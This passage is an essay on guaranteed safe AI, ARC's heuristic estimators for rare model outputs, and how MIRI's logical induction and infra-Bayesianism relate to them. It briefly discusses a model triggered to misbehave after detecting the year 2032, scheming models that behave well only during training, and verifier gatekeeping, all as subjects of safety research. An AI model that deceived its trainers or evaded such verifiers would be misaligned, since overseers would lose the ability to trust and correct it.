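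Their main theorem bounds a different probability, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. They sort all possible predictors into bands by their score on the training objective. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when parameters are still random, and let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The chance of a dangerous predictor is then at most C × R. For example, if R were 1 in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most 1 in a million.

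The inequality follows in a few lines if we assume that C exists, so the safety argument depends on how large R and C are. The authors expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many errors that fit together. They expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. But they say that neither number can be directly computed in practice. Experiments could show that R is larger than claimed, but could not by themselves certify that it is small. The theorem therefore proves a statement about a probability but does not yet give regulators a usable bound on harm.

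The probability in this theorem comes from the randomness of training, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data. The theorem defines danger by the posterior, not by the real world, so a hazard that the data do not reveal may not count. Many individually acceptable answers could also add up to something dangerous. According to the paper, someone must check or assume that even a perfect predictor, with its guardrail, would stay within the limit over a whole deployment.

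LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes its result in similarly careful terms, as a formal case that rests on assumptions and not an absolute guarantee. The case does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, or the safety of larger agents built around the predictor. The paper proposes experiments to test its assumptions. It gives requirements, but no algorithm, for the step that separates claims from facts.

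### ARIA and the cost of proof

Dalrymple worked at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funder, when he co-wrote the 2024 paper. Since mid-2024, ARIA has run a programme called Safeguarded AI, which originally aimed to show that advanced AI could be useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

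Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, that ARIA moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for mathematical modelling and verification because AI had progressed faster than expected. ARIA (2025) had already said that it expected many of the abilities it had planned to fund to arrive without its help, and that it probably would not have found a team worth funding. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It is due to end in late 2027.

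ARIA is betting that AI will greatly reduce the effort that formal verification takes. Verification can work very well. In a programme run by the American military research agency DARPA, formally verified software, including an operating-system kernel called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, among them a crewed helicopter. But the effort needed for a proof has grown steeply with the size of the system. Ammann writes that AI tools stand to change this, though this is a forecast rather than a measured reduction in effort.

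AI has made very long proofs easier to produce. Williams reported, for example, that Alpöge found a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and released it in November 2026. Dalrymple and colleagues hoped for something like this in 2024, when verifying even simple properties of software took a great deal of specialized labour. They proposed training an AI system only on mathematics and computer science and letting it interact only with a theorem prover. People would not need to understand its proofs, because they could read the code of the proof checker, which can be only a few hundred lines long.

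AI can also search for what Ammann calls neural certificates. A certificate is a function that can be used to prove how a system will behave. For a pendulum with friction, energy is a simple certificate. Because the energy keeps falling until the pendulum hangs still, we can prove that the pendulum will come to rest without calculating its path. For a neural network that controls a power grid, nobody could write down a suitable function by hand, but a second neural network might learn one. Checking that the function has the required property is much easier than finding it, so people need to trust only the checker.

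It is less clear that verifying real systems now takes less work overall, because AI also writes software faster, which leaves more to verify. In one test that Ammann cites, the model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job that would have taken engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. She says that the ability to check such software has not kept pace. ARIA is still testing how much AI can help. Its page *Safeguarded AI* announces £22 million for eight projects that will try to produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use, including code on millions of Android devices.

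A famous conjecture is also easier to verify than a product in that people already agree on what has to be proved, as mathematicians did for the Riemann hypothesis long before Alpöge released his proof. For a medical device or a power grid, people first have to write the specification and the world model, and a correct proof is useless if it proves the wrong statement. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on these documents as machines take over the proofs, and ARIA spends part of its money on tools that help people write and examine them.

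Making proofs easier to produce reduces the part of a harm bound that comes from unfinished calculation, but not the uncertainty about how often it rains or which model of the river is right. Cybersecurity is therefore a sensible place to start, since engineers can describe a program's surroundings much more completely than a dam's. Even there, the description can leave something out. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

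## Estimating what a program will do without a proof

AI may make proofs easy to produce, but for a large neural network the useful ones may be far too long to write out in practice. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Jacob Hilton argued that proof is too strict a standard for such networks. ARC researches ways to predict when an AI system will behave dangerously.

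Hilton's evidence came from a study by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on a simple task and then proved lower bounds on its accuracy. Checking every possible input gave the tightest bound but required a very long proof. The shortest proof gave only a trivial lower bound of 0%. Between these extremes, the researchers could shorten a proof by using what they knew about the network's structure, but the bound became looser. Where a proof does not fully work out how parts of the network interact, it must allow for the worst case, even if the interaction makes no difference to the result.

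It is also hard to prove that something has no structure. About a tenth of the digits of pi appear to be 0s, and Hilton gave this as an example of a pattern that mathematicians thought was beyond their ability to prove. They believe it anyway, because nobody has found a reason for any digit to be more common than the others. ARC wants to turn this kind of reasoning into a procedure that a computer can follow.

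### Independent until shown otherwise

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from a rule that mathematicians already use informally. If we have probabilities for A and for B but know nothing about how they are related, we multiply them to estimate the probability of "A and B". If we later notice a connection, we correct the estimate. (This is the same Paul Christiano whose idea led to the 2013 scheme.)

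Take a circuit with three input bits, x1, x2 and x3, each of which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The circuit outputs 1 if

(x1 or x2) and (x1 or x3)

is true. Each bracket is false only when both of its bits are 0, so each is true with probability 0.75. If the brackets were independent, the circuit would output 1 with probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625.

But x1 appears in both brackets, so they are not independent. Each is false a quarter of the time, so if they were independent, both would be false 1/16 of the time. Both are actually false whenever all three bits are 0, which happens 1/8 of the time, or 1/16 more often. Since each bracket's own probability of being true is still 0.75, both must also be true 1/16 more often. Adding 0.0625 to the first estimate gives 0.625, which is exactly right because the circuit outputs 1 for five of the eight possible inputs.

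The correction can also lower an estimate. In an example from the 2022 paper, a circuit outputs 1 when exactly one of two intermediate values is 1. The two values share an input, so they tend to agree. Treating them as independent gives an estimate that the circuit outputs 1 about 47% of the time, but the true figure is 25%.

A circuit with eight possible inputs needs no estimate because a computer can try them all. No computer could try every input to a circuit with 300 input bits, but someone might still notice which parts of the circuit share a bit.

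The same reasoning works for twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2. A number near 10,000 is prime with probability about 1 in 9. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, about 1 in 85 numbers of that size would start a pair, so we'd expect roughly one pair between 10,000 and 10,100. But if x is a prime above 2, x + 2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Similar corrections for divisibility by 3, 5 and larger primes mostly cancel the doubling, and the final estimate is about 30% above the first one.

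Applied to x and x + 1, however, the rule predicts with probability 1 that infinitely many pairs of consecutive numbers are both prime. Anyone who notices that one of the two must be even will reject this prediction. Christiano and colleagues point out that these probabilities allow for chance but not for the possibility that someone will find a connection that changes the whole estimate.

### What an estimator would have to do

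A heuristic estimator is a program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess of the quantity's value. It must return a number even when it is given no arguments, unlike a proof checker, which returns nothing useful until it receives a complete proof.

The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* illustrates this by estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the numbers from 101 to 120. Without any calculation, the natural guess for each digit is 4.5, which gives a total of 90. Learning that the sixth decimal of √101 is 5 should raise the estimate to 90.5. Learning that the sixth decimal of √102 is 4 should then lower it back to 90.

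ARC's researchers listed several conditions that a good estimator should meet. Its estimate for a sum should equal the sum of its estimates for the terms. Once it has a proof that a quantity is not negative, its estimate for that quantity should not be negative either. Repeating an argument or adding an irrelevant one should not change the estimate. The estimator should also presume that quantities are independent unless there is an argument for a connection. In 2022 the researchers knew of no estimator that met all these conditions.

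Their best candidate was cumulant propagation. It follows a calculation step by step and keeps track of averages, correlations between pairs of values, and similar measures for larger groups. It treats any measure it doesn't track as zero, which can produce impossible estimates. Suppose X, Y and Z each have average 0 and variance 1, and that X and Z both have a correlation of 0.9 with Y. If the method doesn't track the correlation c between X and Z, it sets c to zero. The average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is −1.2 + 2c, so the method estimates −1.2, but the average of a square can't be negative. X and Z must be correlated, because both follow Y so closely. Here 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 would be a better default for c and would give 0.42, but the researchers did not know how to extend that repair efficiently to larger groups.

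*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the condition that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, much as a logical inductor learns not to expect its prices to move in a particular direction. The Center tried more than one way to formalize the condition, found problems with each, and left the question open.

### Reasons instead of a track record

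Christiano and colleagues observe that a logical inductor, whose guarantees hold in the limit, would not change its probability for "there are infinitely many twin primes" just because someone had found the argument above. It would give weight to arguments of that kind only after many predictions based on them had turned out to be good. A heuristic estimator has to produce a single estimate from the stated arguments, with no record to learn from.

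This would help an engineer assess a single controller. She could see which connections the calculation included and look for others, which she could not do from a logical inductor's price.

ARC also wants its estimator to avoid generalizing from samples. Suppose a program has n input bits, the arguments so far suggest that it almost always outputs 0, and someone runs it on 100 random inputs and gets 1 every time. An ordinary statistician would conclude that it nearly always outputs 1. ARC's estimator should revise its estimate only for the 100 inputs checked, out of 2^n, until someone gives a reason to expect the others to behave the same way.

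That looks perverse, since the statistician is almost certainly right, and Christiano and colleagues agree that sampling gives much more convincing evidence in such a case. But the samples show only that there must be some reason for the pattern, and someone who doesn't know the reason can't tell whether it will still apply when the inputs change. Test drives of a self-driving car have the same limitation. Sampling is also of little use for failures too rare to appear in the sample.

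### Rare outputs of language models

A failure that never occurs in training can still matter. A deployed system may receive far more inputs than it did in training, and some people will deliberately search for inputs that make it misbehave. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested how well one can estimate the probability of such an event in three small transformers, with one, two and four layers. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Wu and Hilton defined eight ways of generating random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or jumbles of Spanish tokens, and asked how often the model would choose a particular token next.

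To find the true answers, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each type. They then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model. Plain sampling would usually see no examples at all. (At the bottom of the range, even the 4.3 billion runs would contain only about four, so the "true" answers there are themselves rough.)

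Two of the methods used importance sampling, which looks for inputs that make the rare output more likely, samples mostly from those, and then reweights the results to correct for the oversampling. If an input is sampled 1,000 times as often as it normally would be, each rare output it produces counts as a thousandth of one. One method adjusted each position in the text separately and did better on the smaller models. The other could also account for combinations of tokens, which helped on the larger models.

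The other two methods examined values inside the network. Quadratic Logit Decomposition records the network's internal values just before the output and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then applies the presumption of independence, which allows any first part to be paired with any second part, so 65,536 records yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The last method, a simple baseline, fitted a bell curve to the margin by which the chosen token fell short of the highest-scoring token.

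Both versions of importance sampling beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which in turn beat the bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than giving the same guess for every token. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which is zero when the estimate is exact. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores only 1.4, so the score punishes underestimates more, as a safety engineer would want. But before scoring, the researchers also adjusted each method's raw estimates with a curve fitted to the known answers for other tokens. Nobody would have those answers for a catastrophe that had never happened.

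Searching for bad inputs worked better than reasoning about independence. Wu and Hilton still wanted to develop methods that reason about independence, because a search can fail completely. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Finding an input that produces one particular code is infeasible, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate also amounts to training it on the bad inputs the search found, which developers already do. An estimate that doesn't depend on finding examples might let them reduce failures that nobody has found.

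The experiment was far from a real safety case. The tokens in each input were independent, unlike those in real text. A developer could also simply block a single dangerous token, but the behaviour people worry about involves long outputs or actions in the world.

### Competing with sampling

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted a more concrete goal, to estimate a network's average output at least as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains how this could matter for safety. Suppose a detector classes an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 1 in 10^18. Sampling would need about 10^18 runs to estimate that probability directly, while estimating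 the probability of each condition separately would take about three million runs in total.

ARC conjectures that something similar is possible for every neural network. Each network should have an explanation of its structure, roughly no longer than the network itself, that lets an estimator match sampling on average. People would not have to understand the explanation. The estimator must handle a random selection of questions about the network, so that the explanation can't just contain the answer. ARC also hopes to build each explanation during training, using about as much compute as the training itself. It regards doubling the compute as a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

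The first full results are for untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied multilayer perceptrons with random weights. In these simple networks, each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's values and applies a fixed function to each sum. Given a network's weights, their algorithm estimates the network's average output over random inputs without running it on any. The algorithm uses cumulant propagation, which calculates averages, correlations and higher-order measures for each layer from those of the layer before.

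For networks of a fixed depth and large width n, they proved that sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a typical error of ε. Their best algorithm needs only n/ε² when ε is small enough. The proof assumes that the function applied in each layer is a polynomial. In experiments with a more common function and a width of 256, sampling would have needed around 1,000 times as much computation to match the algorithm on networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as much with four. With eight, the most detailed version of the algorithm did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the current code spends most of its running time on other steps.

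The algorithm's advantage grew for rare events. With the computation needed for 5,695 samples, sampling becomes useless for probabilities much below 1 in 5,695. The algorithm's error was under 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller, about 1 in 570,000. It remained more accurate than the alternatives until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1 in 5,695.

This is an advance on the 2024 experiments, where reasoning about independence did worse than search. But a network with random weights does nothing useful, and the presumption of independence is so accurate for it because it lacks structure. Wu and colleagues expect that estimates for trained networks will have to account for how training shaped the weights. When they used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. Their inputs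 also follow a known formula, and nobody has such a formula for the text that people send to a language model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which studies trained language models, returns to sampling, in a form adapted to rare events.

The Alignment Research Center has since launched a public contest with AIcrowd to improve its algorithms for random networks. In *Returning to ARC*, the center's executive director calls the wider plan to explain and correct trained networks an "ambitious bet".

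### An estimate is not a bound

The true value cannot lie beyond a correctly proved bound, whereas a heuristic estimate can be wrong in either direction and by any amount. In the circuit with the shared bit, someone who knows only that each bracket is true with probability 0.75 can prove that both are true with probability between 0.5 and 0.75. The estimate of 0.5625 is more precise than that range only because it assumes that the brackets are independent, which turned out to be false.

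For a catastrophe, the gap between the upper bound and the estimate can be enormous. If three conditions each hold for one input in a million, all three hold together for at most one in a million, however they are related. Multiplying the three probabilities gives an estimate of 1 in 10^18, but this assumes the conditions are independent. If a single hidden fault caused all three, the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion.

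Taking account of one connection that is far from obvious can move an estimate from 1 to 0, as happens with Fermat's last theorem. The theorem says that a^n + b^n = c^n has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is above 2. Christiano and colleagues treat the relevant coincidences between numbers as independent and, before checking any cases, get a 2.8% chance of a solution for n = 4. For n = 3 they get 100%, with about three solutions expected among numbers up to a million, although there are none. A solution for n = 3 would generate an endless family of others, and a careful version of that argument shows that every large solution comes from a smaller one, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all.

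The method has successes too. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive integers. The presumption of independence suggests there are infinitely many, spread very thinly, and Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988.

Correct arguments can also mislead. Suppose A, B and C are each either 1 or −1 and nothing else is known, so the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is 1 raises the estimate to 1, but if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1 and the new estimate is further off. Someone who wanted a high estimate could find many such facts and present only the favourable ones. Letting an opponent reply does not always help. For some quantities the estimate never settles, however many arguments are considered, and guaranteed safe AI requires estimates to converge. Christiano and colleagues think that only badly behaved quantities have this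 problem. They add that anyone using an estimate from an untrusted source should consider how that source chose the arguments. A company seeking permission to release its own system would be such a source.

Part of ARC's case for using estimates anyway is that the bounds available for large networks may be too loose to help. For the small transformer in the proof study, a heuristic explanation came much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds did. The explanation estimated the effect of the interactions it left out, while the proofs had to allow for the worst case.

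Hilton also proposes surprise accounting, a way to check whether an explanation has missed something. His example is a circuit with eight input bits that looks random but outputs "true" for all 256 inputs. With no explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coin tosses that all land heads, or 256 bits of surprise. The last step of the circuit is an "or", which is true three quarters of the time, and noticing this reduces the total to about 107 bits. A closer look shows that the bottom half of the circuit always gives the opposite answer to the top half, so one of them must be true. That explains the output completely, and the total falls to the 23 bits needed to describe the pattern. A large total would be a warning that the explanation had missed some structure.

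Hilton could be sure that 23 bits was about the minimum because he had built the circuit himself. For a trained network, ARC hopes to compare the total with the amount of optimization that went into training. This may not catch a scheming model, meaning one that behaves well only to get through training. A participant in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* objected that the explanation would have to cover the scheming, which does nothing for the model's measured performance, without also covering countless other irrelevant details. Someone who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that its answers to most such questions were much clearer than a year earlier, though not necessarily more comforting.

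ARC's other argument is about training. Ordinary training may never sample a rare disaster, so the model may never learn to avoid it. If developers could estimate the probability of the disaster from the network's structure, they could train the model to reduce it without waiting for an example. The estimate doesn't have to be a bound, as long as lowering it also lowers the real risk. But training would also reward any change that lowered the estimate by creating a connection the estimator overlooks.

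## Whether the earlier work anticipated guaranteed safe AI

Paul Christiano helped invent both the 2013 scheme and heuristic estimators, but the connection between MIRI's work and guaranteed safe AI is harder to establish. MIRI's researchers may have anticipated guaranteed safe AI by working on the same problem first, whether or not anyone later read their work. They may also, or instead, have influenced it by supplying ideas that its founders used for a different problem.

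### Arguments for anticipation

Both groups accept probabilities where they can't get proofs. Guaranteed safe AI mostly proves that the probability of harm is low, whereas logical induction gives probabilities to statements that nobody has proved.

Long before 2013, engineers could also put probabilities into their guarantees, using methods that don't depend on agent foundations. For writing specifications, Dalrymple and colleagues mention a logic that Hansson and Jonsson published in 1994, which can express that something will happen within a given time with at least a given probability. They also cite a 1975 introduction to fault trees, which engineers use to calculate how often a system fails from how often its parts fail. For example, if two independent safeguards each fail at most once in 1,000 uses, they fail together at most once in a million.

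Limited computation is a closer link between the two. The 2024 definition of guaranteed safe AI requires a guarantee that takes "bounded computational resources" into account, and Garrabrant and his co-authors also wanted a theory of reasoners that can't compute everything. But their theorems describe how such a reasoner's beliefs develop. In guaranteed safe AI, the verifier has limited computing power, and the theorem that matters is about the system it checks. A verifier that runs out of time may produce no useful result about that system, whereas a logical inductor assigns a probability to every sentence at every time step.

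Garrabrant and colleagues also wrote in 2016 that they wanted tools to help AI scientists attain "novel statistical guarantees" in settings where reliability is hard to assure. Their example was an AI system that reasons about the behaviour of programs, or about its own beliefs and its effects on the world. They hoped designers could relate such a system's heuristics to an ideal like logical induction. Out of context, the quoted phrase sounds like a reference to guaranteed safe AI, which came eight years later.

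That kind of guarantee would concern how well a system reasons, so an engineer could have it and still not know how often the town will flood. The passage does show that the two groups had similar hopes, because a world model describes a system's effects on the world.

### Arguments that the problems differ

One argument against anticipation is that the two groups looked beyond plain proof for different reasons. MIRI's researchers were responding to theorems that limit what a consistent theory can prove about itself, whereas Dalrymple and his co-authors can't fully describe the world and may find the proofs they need impractical to produce.

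The contrast between limits in principle and limits in practice fits the Löbian obstacle and the 2013 scheme, which was a way round Tarski's theorem. It therefore separates the work of 2013 from that of 2024, but it works much less well for logical induction, which dates from 2016. Logical omniscience is an unrealistic assumption of probability theory, not a limit on what proofs can settle. A proof that settles the 87,653rd digit of pi exists, and the reasoner just hasn't found it. An engineer whose program is too large to verify may be in the same position.

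The better argument is that guaranteed safe AI usually still relies on proof. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, which Dalrymple posted as davidad in December 2022, proposed that AI systems search for a safe policy and a formally verified program check it. AI heuristics could help with the check, but they "can only affect the checker's computational cost and not its correctness". If the heuristics are poor, the check takes longer or never finishes, but the program does not approve an unsafe policy. In a logical inductor, by contrast, poor traders distort the price until they run out of money.

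The other difference is in subject matter, since Garrabrant and colleagues state that their paper deals entirely with logical uncertainty. Whether that makes their problem a different one depends on an engineer's situation.

### A robot among known risks

For example, a delivery robot in a warehouse might face random hazards whose probabilities are known. The robot passes 50 corners a day. At each corner, there is a 1 in 100 chance that someone steps out, and when that happens the robot fails to stop 1 time in 1,000. The risk is therefore 1 in 100,000 per corner. Adding the risks for all 50 corners gives a risk of at most 1 in 2,000 per day, even if the events at different corners are not independent.

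Guaranteed safe AI was designed for cases like this. It provides a proved bound on a probability, which a regulator can use immediately if the warehouse figures are right. Logical induction adds almost nothing. For a logical inductor, "the daily risk in this model is at most 1 in 2,000" would be one more theorem, and the probability it assigns to that theorem would eventually approach 1.

In the 2024 paper's example of a self-driving car, the world model covers a set of driving scenarios and treats other road users' behaviour as random. Outside those scenarios, a backup system has to meet a smaller safety specification that depends on weaker assumptions. The probabilities represent uncertainty about what happens on the road, not about the result of an unfinished calculation.

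### A program that is too long to run

Suppose instead that nothing is random. The engineers have the dam controller's program and a complete record of one year's weather, but simulating the year would take a century. The probability of a flood is then either 0 or 1. A sound verifier that has not settled the question can only report a range from 0 to 1, because any narrower range would exclude one of the two answers.

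Logical induction applies here, but it gives the engineers no guarantee. A logical inductor can assign a probability such as 90% to "the town stays dry", but the engineers can't tell whether more computation would change that number much. Heuristic estimators are a later attempt at the same question.

The 2024 framework for guaranteed safe AI allows estimates that become accurate only as the verifier gets more computing time. MIRI's researchers had already studied what a reasoner should believe in the meantime, which is the strongest case that their work anticipated the framework.

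Engineers can often avoid the question, however, because even if a program would take too long to run, there may be a short proof about its behavior. For example, a counter that starts at 0 and goes up by 2 at each step will never show an odd number. Verification tools look for arguments of this kind. They have improved quickly, and each improvement replaces some logical uncertainty with an ordinary proof. In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an April 2023 explanation of Dalrymple's plan, Kolly and Segerie report that the best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022. They credit a technique called branch and bound, which divides the possible inputs into regions, calculates limits on the network's output in each region, and subdivides the regions where those limits are too loose.

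### Doubt between two world models

Suppose instead that the engineers have finished all their calculations. They have proved that the flood risk is 1 in 2,000 a year if the climate is mild and 1 in 50 if it is stormy, but they don't know which climate they live in. They might find out from more rainfall records, but not from more computing.

If they give the stormy climate a probability of 10%, the overall risk is

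0.9 × 0.0005 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.00245,

or about 1 in 400. If they are unwilling to put a probability on the climate, they can still guarantee that the risk is at most 1 in 50. They could also allow for every possible mixture of the two climates, and the guarantee would stay the same, because no average of two risks is higher than the larger one.

Guaranteed safe AI covers both approaches. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail compromises between them by assuming the worst case but excluding models that the data have made implausible. Logical induction, as Garrabrant and colleagues presented it in 2016, has no theorem about which climate is the real one. They suggested that a logical inductor could also learn from observations but left this for later work, which Vanessa Kosoy took up.

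### An agent that judges its successor

Guaranteed safe AI mostly avoids the Löbian obstacle, the problem that started MIRI's work on proof. An outside verifier chosen by people checks each AI system. The verifier can check a successor like any other system, without having to prove that its own proofs are trustworthy.

The 2024 definition requires the world model to cover every future effect of the system that bears on safety, including building a successor. If the dam controller may write and install new control software, the verifier has to allow for every program the controller might install. It would be easier to forbid the controller to install anything the verifier has not checked.

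The other way is to let an AI system replace the verifier. Suppose it proposes a faster verifier that issues approvals without showing its proofs, and both verifiers use the same theory. The old verifier would then have to prove that whatever the new one proves is true, which Löb's theorem prevents. People can avoid this problem by keeping a small proof checker they have read themselves. AI can then improve the search for proofs without limit, as long as that checker still examines each proof.

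Logical induction only partly solves the original problem, because its self-trust theorem covers only the reasoner's own later beliefs and allows errors that vanish only in the limit. Guaranteed safe AI gives a firmer result by having someone other than the agent make the judgment, which works as long as people stay in charge of the verifier. MIRI's researchers, however, wanted to understand an agent that has to make the judgment itself.

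In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy described a related difficulty. An agent that improves itself has to reason about itself, but it can't have a perfect model of itself, because it would have to model its own modelling, and so on without end. The true description of its world includes the agent, so that description is not among the theories the agent can consider. This also matters for guaranteed safe AI, because Bengio and his co-authors assume that the true theory is on the guardrail's list.

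### What the 2024 paper cites

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" cites neither the 2013 paper on probabilistic reflection nor "Logical Induction", although Dalrymple and colleagues knew of MIRI. They cite a 2015 paper by Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and Yudkowsky on corrigible AI systems, which let people correct them. They also cite Yudkowsky's early writing on friendly AI and a paper Garrabrant co-wrote about measures that stop working once they become targets.

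"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" describes relevant existing work mostly from established parts of computer science and engineering, such as learning theory, formal verification, automated planning and safety engineering. It traces the separation of world model, specification and verifier back to the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described in 1961. A missing citation is weak evidence by itself that a work had no influence, because authors often leave out things that influenced them. But the paper names many other influences, and they are enough to account for most of the framework.

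Joseph Halpern, one of the authors, also knew about logical omniscience from another field, the logic of knowledge. He co-wrote *Reasoning About Knowledge* (1995), a standard text in that field, which discusses the problem at length and which Garrabrant and colleagues cite.

Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Dalrymple realized at the Bletchley Summit, the AI safety meeting that Britain hosted in November 2023, that their research agendas were similar. According to the acknowledgements, this was a key cause of the paper. Guaranteed safe AI therefore grew out of several agendas, and MIRI could have influenced one without influencing the others. MIRI has a documented link to Dalrymple's agenda through Kosoy.

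### From logical inductors to sets of probabilities

Kosoy, a research associate at MIRI, had been working on what she called incomplete models. In an informal note, *towards learning incomplete models using inner prediction*, she proposed combining them with logical inductors. She then argued in *A measure-theoretic generalization of logical induction* (Kosoy, 2017) that the principles of logical induction apply far beyond logic. The main result came in May 2017 in *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017), which applied the method to predicting observations.

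An incomplete model describes some features of the world and leaves the rest open. Formally, it is a convex set of probability distributions, any of which might be the true one. Convex means that the set also contains every mixture of its members. In one of Kosoy's examples, every second bit in a sequence repeats the bit before it. The model does not restrict the other bits, and an adversary could even choose them after seeing the forecasts. Another example is a sensor with three possible readings that gives a random reading 30% of the time. Each reading then has a probability of at least 10%, whatever the sensor is measuring.

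Kosoy proved that for any list of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose predictions will come to agree, with probability 1, with every model on the list that the world satisfies. The proof uses a market, as logical induction does, but with gamblers in place of traders. Suppose the forecaster kept giving only 80% probability to the next bit being a repeat. A gambler could pay 80 cents each time and collect $1. But the forecaster always chooses its probabilities so that the gamblers as a group expect no profit, which limits what any one of them can win. The forecast must therefore approach 100%.

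This means the list needs to contain only a true but partial description of the world, rather than a complete one. As with logical induction, however, the theorem is about the limit, so it gives no bound on the risk of a flood tomorrow. Kosoy also chose not to analyze how much computing the forecaster needs, although limited computing was the original reason for logical induction.

Kosoy's method clearly draws on logical induction, which she describes it as generalizing, though she notes that an older theory, defensive forecasting, contains similar ideas. MIRI's *New paper* (2018), which announced her result, also presents it as building on logical inductors and as proof that their methods are useful for predictions unrelated to logic.

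*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, posted in 2020 by Alex Appel and Kosoy under the names Diffractor and Vanessa, replaced this work with a more general theory called infra-Bayesianism. An infra-Bayesian agent considers a set of possible environments and picks the policy that does best in the worst of them. Appel and Kosoy jokingly describe the agent as playing against "Murphy", who always picks the worst environment.

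The hard part was to find a rule for learning from observations. In their example, an agent sees a fair coin land and then has to say "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two environments and can't say how likely either is:

- In the first environment, it receives 1 if it names the side the coin shows and 0 otherwise.
- In the second, it receives 0.5 whenever the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, it receives 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

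Suppose the agent plans to say "tails" if the coin lands tails, and the coin lands heads. Both answers now look equally good, since each pays 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. But before the toss, the plan for tails contributed 0.5 to the expected payoff in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. Once the payoff from heads is added, a policy of saying "heads" when the coin lands heads has a total expected payoff of 1 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second, while saying "tails" has 0.5 and 0.75. The worst case is 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", so the agent should say "tails".

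To get this right, the agent has to remember what it stood to gain if the coin had landed the other way. An agent that forgets this may abandon its best plan as soon as it sees the coin, so it would have good reason not to trust its later self. Infra-Bayesianism is therefore also relevant to MIRI's older question of whether an agent can trust its successors.

### How Dalrymple used infra-Bayesianism

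Dalrymple's 2022 plan calls for an infra-Bayesian world model that people can understand, and for proofs that a policy is safe in every version of the world the model allows. Kolly and Segerie, whose account Dalrymple proofread, explain that this approach is attractive because engineers can include several competing scientific theories without assigning a probability to each, then calculate what happens in the worst case. This helps with possibilities that people know about but can't quantify, though not with those that nobody has thought of.

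The approach was largely untested. Kolly and Segerie knew of no infra-Bayesian simulation of any size, and reported Kosoy's claim that only three people fully understood the theory. A commenter pointed out that the plan needs sets of models broad enough to expose an AI system's hidden schemes, but narrow enough for some useful policy to pass. The commenter thought there should be a small example in which this works, and reported that Dalrymple agreed and meant to demonstrate one.

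In March 2024, Dalrymple added a note that his programme thesis for ARIA had largely replaced this draft, though he still regarded Safeguarded AI as an open agency architecture. The world models in the 2024 paper may also return sets of probability distributions. The paper cites Kosoy once, in a list of research on nondeterminism that also includes work from mathematics, computer science and robotics.

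Logical induction is connected to guaranteed safe AI through Kosoy and then Dalrymple, but the idea that reached Dalrymple did not come from logical induction. In a footnote to the plan, Dalrymple says he mostly uses "infra-Bayesian" to mean credal sets, which are convex sets of probability distributions. He adds that many people have discovered versions of this idea, including Gustave Choquet, Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, who all worked on it decades before MIRI existed. Kosoy was already thinking about incomplete models when she combined them with logical inductors. Logical induction contributed the market to that combination, and Dalrymple's plan does not include a market.

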